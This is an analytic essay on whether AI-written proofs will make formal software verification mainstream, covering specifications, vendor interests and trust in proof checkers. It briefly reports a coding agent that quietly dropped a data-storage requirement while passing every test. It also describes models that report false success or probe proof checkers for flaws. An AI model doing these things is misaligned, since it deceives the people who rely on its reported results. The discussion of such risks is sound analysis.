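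Wayne also thinks that sceptics who ask "how do you know you have the right specification?" are usually asking whether the customer wants the program at all, which proof was never supposed to settle. Proving that a program sorts a list is a waste of time if the customer wanted something else. He replies that a team can experiment first and verify once it knows what the customer wants. He adds that some requirements are safe to assume from the start, because no customer wants random crashes or security holes.

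### The prediction and the tweet

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that cheap AI-written proofs would make verification mainstream. He would rather have AI-generated code proved correct than reviewed by a human, and he looked forward to not reading such code at all. He acknowledged that the difficulty would move to the specification, but considered that progress because a specification is much easier to write than a proof. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison endorsed Kleppmann's argument the next day, adding that models make verification languages easier to work with.

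Many programmers who replied online were unconvinced. A common objection was that companies that can't keep their tests passing won't agree on a precise specification either, and that AI doesn't solve this problem. Kleppmann had partly anticipated this objection, since he suspected that culture would soon hold verification back more than technology. Others expected lighter methods, such as property-based tests and stricter types, to spread instead. Some pointed out that type checking is already a limited kind of formal verification, and that most programmers use it without calling it that.

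The argument resumed in September 2026, when Boris Cherny posted that Claude had found bugs by formalising an Anthropic software kit. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, say the post received about a million views. Tolmach and Klaus write that some readers who replied concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others accused everyone of "larping", or playing a part. They call the backlash half right because the bugs were real, but finding them didn't establish that the rest of the code was correct.

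Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomed the attention to TLA+ but called it "nonsense" that formal methods would solve agentic software development once and for all. One reason is that some properties can't be expressed directly in TLA+. A TLA+ property describes one run of a system at a time, which is enough to say that two traffic lights are never green together. But a program keeps a password secret only if an outsider sees the same thing whatever the password is, so checking secrecy requires comparing two runs, for instance by modelling two copies of the system side by side.

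### Does most software have a specification?

Although Galois sells formal-methods work, its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that some software has no precise specification to verify it against. The company argues that, with enough money, mathematicians could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, because people know what a compiler should do, but that they couldn't verify a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is.

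Even a document format can be hard to specify formally. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but many PDF files break it. People blame the reader program when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own way, and two readers can show the same file differently. In a large collection that Galois studied, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. After several years on a government-funded project, Galois had a formal specification of PDF that still didn't match what real readers do or settle what they should do.

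A programmer in one online debate gave a smaller example. A model could prove that a program accepts exactly the e-mail addresses that the published standard allows. But mail services ignore parts of the standard, so the program would reject some working addresses. The programmer recommended checking for an @ sign and sending a test message instead.

The best reply is Wayne's distinction between full and partial verification. Nobody can specify a whole browser or social network, but one can still prove that the browser's image decoder never reads outside its memory, or that the network follows its rules about who may see a post. Parts that depend on outside systems are harder to verify. In an online shop, one can prove that refunds never exceed what the customer paid, but not that the bank sent the money. One can still assume that each call to the bank either succeeds or reports a failure,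 prove the rest, and test the assumption separately.

The amount of software with parts like these will vary by industry. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in any real production system. If that is still roughly right, then for a lot of code, about all anyone could usefully prove is that it doesn't crash.

### Is the specification as hard to write as the program?

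A full specification is sometimes as detailed as the program it describes. De Millo and colleagues mention the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The specification and the program both have to list every rate, and a clerk who copies a rate wrongly can make the same mistake in both.

Other programs are far longer than their specifications. One engineer reports specifications of one to three pages for floating-point operations that took 30,000 lines of hardware code. In software, lean-zip's theorem takes one line, however complicated the compression algorithm gets. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, suggests that a short theorem like this could speed up development, because an agent could keep rewriting the code to make it faster as long as it could prove the theorem again each time.

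Lorica also describes a failure in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data, and the result passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if somebody had written that requirement into the theorem. It is easy to leave a requirement out of a short specification. Wayne's quick example of a theorem about a sorting function was "this returns sorted lists", the same weak theorem as in the earlier sorting example. He meant it only as an illustration, but a busy programmer might use it as a complete specification.

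Some programmers who learned formal methods at university say they found mistakes harder to spot in a specification than in code. That may be partly because they had written a lot of code and very few specifications. The objection applies to payroll software but not to compression, so a team should consider it for each component before deciding what to verify.

### What happens when the requirements change?

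De Millo and colleagues wrote that real specifications change daily or even hourly, and that a proof may not carry over to a program that differs by one line. Galois has met the same problem with clients. When its engineers report that a system doesn't match its specification, the client may reply that it changed that six months ago.

The 1979 version assumed that each new proof would take a person years. Agents can now repair many broken proofs, so a change wastes much less human work. Spiwack still thought he would have finished his solver sooner without any proofs, though. Many theorems also still apply after the program changes. A compression library can change its algorithm and keep the same one-line theorem, and a requirement that a program never crash doesn't depend on its current features.

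A stronger version of the objection is that people often find out what they want from software by building it. One programmer contrasts this with TeX, the typesetting program that Donald Knuth could plan thoroughly because printers had spent 500 years working out how a page should look. A start-up testing an idea has no comparable experience to draw on. It makes little sense to prove detailed properties of a prototype that the company may throw away next week, even if the proof takes little effort.

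Whether a mature product is worth proving correct is partly a question of values. In chip design, where one fault can cost millions, an engineer reports that up to three people work on verification for every designer. A software company can usually fix a bug cheaply with a patch, but its users live with the bug until the patch arrives, and nobody can determine by measurement how much their trouble should count.

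### Who will read what the models write?

De Millo and colleagues worried that nobody would read the proofs. Sceptics now have the same concern about the theorems, because models can write them faster than people can review them.

Reading a specification also takes skill. One commentator argues that the people who get good results from AI-assisted formal methods already got good results without AI, and estimates that learning to understand a specification takes about 90% of the effort of learning formal methods. Taylor's ten hours of Lean classes suggest otherwise, but he already knew exactly what his theorems should say, an advantage many programmers lack.

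Kleppmann hopes that models will translate specifications into ordinary language and back, and calls the danger of losing something in translation "a manageable risk". Keles was more worried in his December 2025 essay, where he counts the translator as part of the trusted base because no machine can confirm that a formal statement matches one in ordinary language. The faithfulness studies partly support both of them, since the newest models translate textbook mathematics well but still write weak specifications for software.

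Researchers could test this objection by giving working engineers specifications with planted faults, some with a model's explanation and some without, and counting how many faults each group finds.

### Do the sellers promise too much?

Software described as verified can still have serious bugs, and a dispute over such bugs turned bitter in February 2026. Symbolic Software said in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that it had published five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, along with a paper called *Verification Theatre*. The firm also said that Cryspen had blocked its GitHub account, rejected working fixes and accused it of bad faith. A week later, Cryspen published a long reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification.

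That is one side's account, and Symbolic Software is a firm in the same field, but other people can check the bugs independently. As with lean-zip, the faults may lie in code that no theorem covers, but a customer who sees the whole library labelled "verified" is unlikely to ask which functions the label covers. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a similar lesson from the lean-zip bug hunt, that verification is "only as strong as the questions you think to ask".

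Anthropic opens its account of the no-crash proofs by saying that defenders need ways to prove code "free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The theorems establish much less, as a careful reader can learn from the page's chapter on limitations, but a reader who stops after the opening gets the wrong idea.

Nearly everyone in the debate has something to gain from it. For example, Lorica introduces Leo de Moura as the chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean and a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business.

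| Who | Interest | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Moura | Created Lean and leads its design | AI makes proof practical at scale |
| Cherny | Leads Claude Code, which Anthropic sells | Formalising code with Claude finds real bugs |
| Tolmach and Klaus | Work for a verification company | The proofs are useful, but specification is the bottleneck |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Work for a company that builds verification tools | TLA+ checks a model of the software, not the software |
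| Galois | Sells formal-methods work | Most systems have no coherent specification |
| Wayne | Teaches TLA+ and sells a book on logic | Good for concurrent designs, no cure-all |
| Kleppmann | Takes donations for his writing | Verification will become mainstream |
| Keles | Works on software testing | Use both proof and testing |

Companies that sell tools or services have written some of the clearest accounts of what proofs can't do. One of them, Galois, is also enthusiastic about formal verification. Its *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for every compiler to carry machine-checked guarantees. This is consistent with its doubts about browsers, because compilers are among the few systems it thinks people know how to specify. Galois also sells this kind of work. When a company has a commercial interest, readers have good reason to read the theorem before the announcement, but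 not to assume that the theorem is weak.

### Do engineers stop understanding their code?

Some programmers have moved far from their code. In an extreme case, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Cherny had not written any by hand for eight months. Some programmers think working this way destroys the understanding a team most needs. They argue that people learn how a system works by solving its problems themselves, and that they need this knowledge when the system fails or has to change. A proof could make the problem worse by giving them an excuse not to look at the code.

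According to Aktagon, Gavran rejects the 1979 version of this fear because it assumes the worst about the tools and the engineers. That reply is weak now that Kleppmann, who supports verification, lists not having to look at the code as one of its attractions. A better reply is that writing a specification is a way to understand a system. Spiwack's experience with his solver supports both sides, because the specifications made him learn most of the code, but he lost track of the proofs.

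Part of the disagreement is factual and could be tested by measuring how long teams take to repair or extend a verified program that a model wrote, compared with one they wrote themselves. The rest is about what people want from their work, which a better proof checker won't change. An engineer may think somebody should understand the software that runs a hospital even if it never fails, much as Friedman thinks mathematicians should understand a theorem that Lean has already checked.

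### What if the model can't be trusted at all?

Some engineers distrust proofs from language models because the models invent facts, take shortcuts and report success when they have failed. Nobody can settle this concern by verifying the model itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about AI systems, points out that even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

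Independent checking gets around this for the proof. Suppose a share p of the proofs a model submits are bogus, and the checker accepts a bogus proof with probability b and every good one. Then the share of accepted proofs that are bogus is

$$\frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)}$$

If 99% of submitted proofs are bogus but the checker accepts only one bogus proof in a million, about 0.01% of the accepted proofs are bogus. The accepted proofs are therefore very reliable even if the model is terrible. If the checker instead accepts one bogus proof in a thousand, the share of accepted proofs that are bogus rises to about 9%.

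An error-prone model produces more invalid proofs, but this hardly matters while the checker almost never accepts one. The more serious risk is a model that searches for flaws in the checker, because this makes it more likely that an invalid proof will be accepted. Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, but the 2026 bugs in proof-checking kernels showed that this was too confident. Checking each proof with several kernels reduces the risk again, unless the kernels share a fault.

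The kernel also checks only the proof. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people experienced in formal methods, broadly supports using AI for verification but criticises the assumption that "formal = slopless", where "slop" means careless machine-made work.

So the objection holds when the model writes the theorem statement as well as the code and proof, and nobody else examines the statement, but not when a person has approved it. Engineers who distrust models can still use them for verification, provided they control what the theorem states.

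### Keles's compromise

By November 2026, Keles thought the argument over adoption was finished and that AI had made verification mainstream. He cites the growing number of start-ups, the binary proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, and interest from developers of the coding tools Codex and Cursor. This is good evidence that the software industry is paying attention, but weaker evidence of everyday use, because most of it comes from a few large projects and posts by prominent people.

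Some software engineers are not reassured when they hear that a system has been formally verified. They find a bug report more convincing because a person can read it and reproduce the bug. The hard part of checking a proof is checking everything around it, such as the definitions and the model of the machine.

Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and clear requirements, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has guidelines but no formula. One can prove particular facts about the seat, but he doesn't think it has a single notion of correctness that anyone could verify. This is one reason he wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible.

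His other reason, which resembles an argument De Millo and colleagues made in 1979, is that most new verified software lacks the outside review that CompCert and seL4 had. He thinks machines should read the proofs, because they do it better, but somebody has to give the definitions and theorems the kind of attention that mathematicians give to one another's work.
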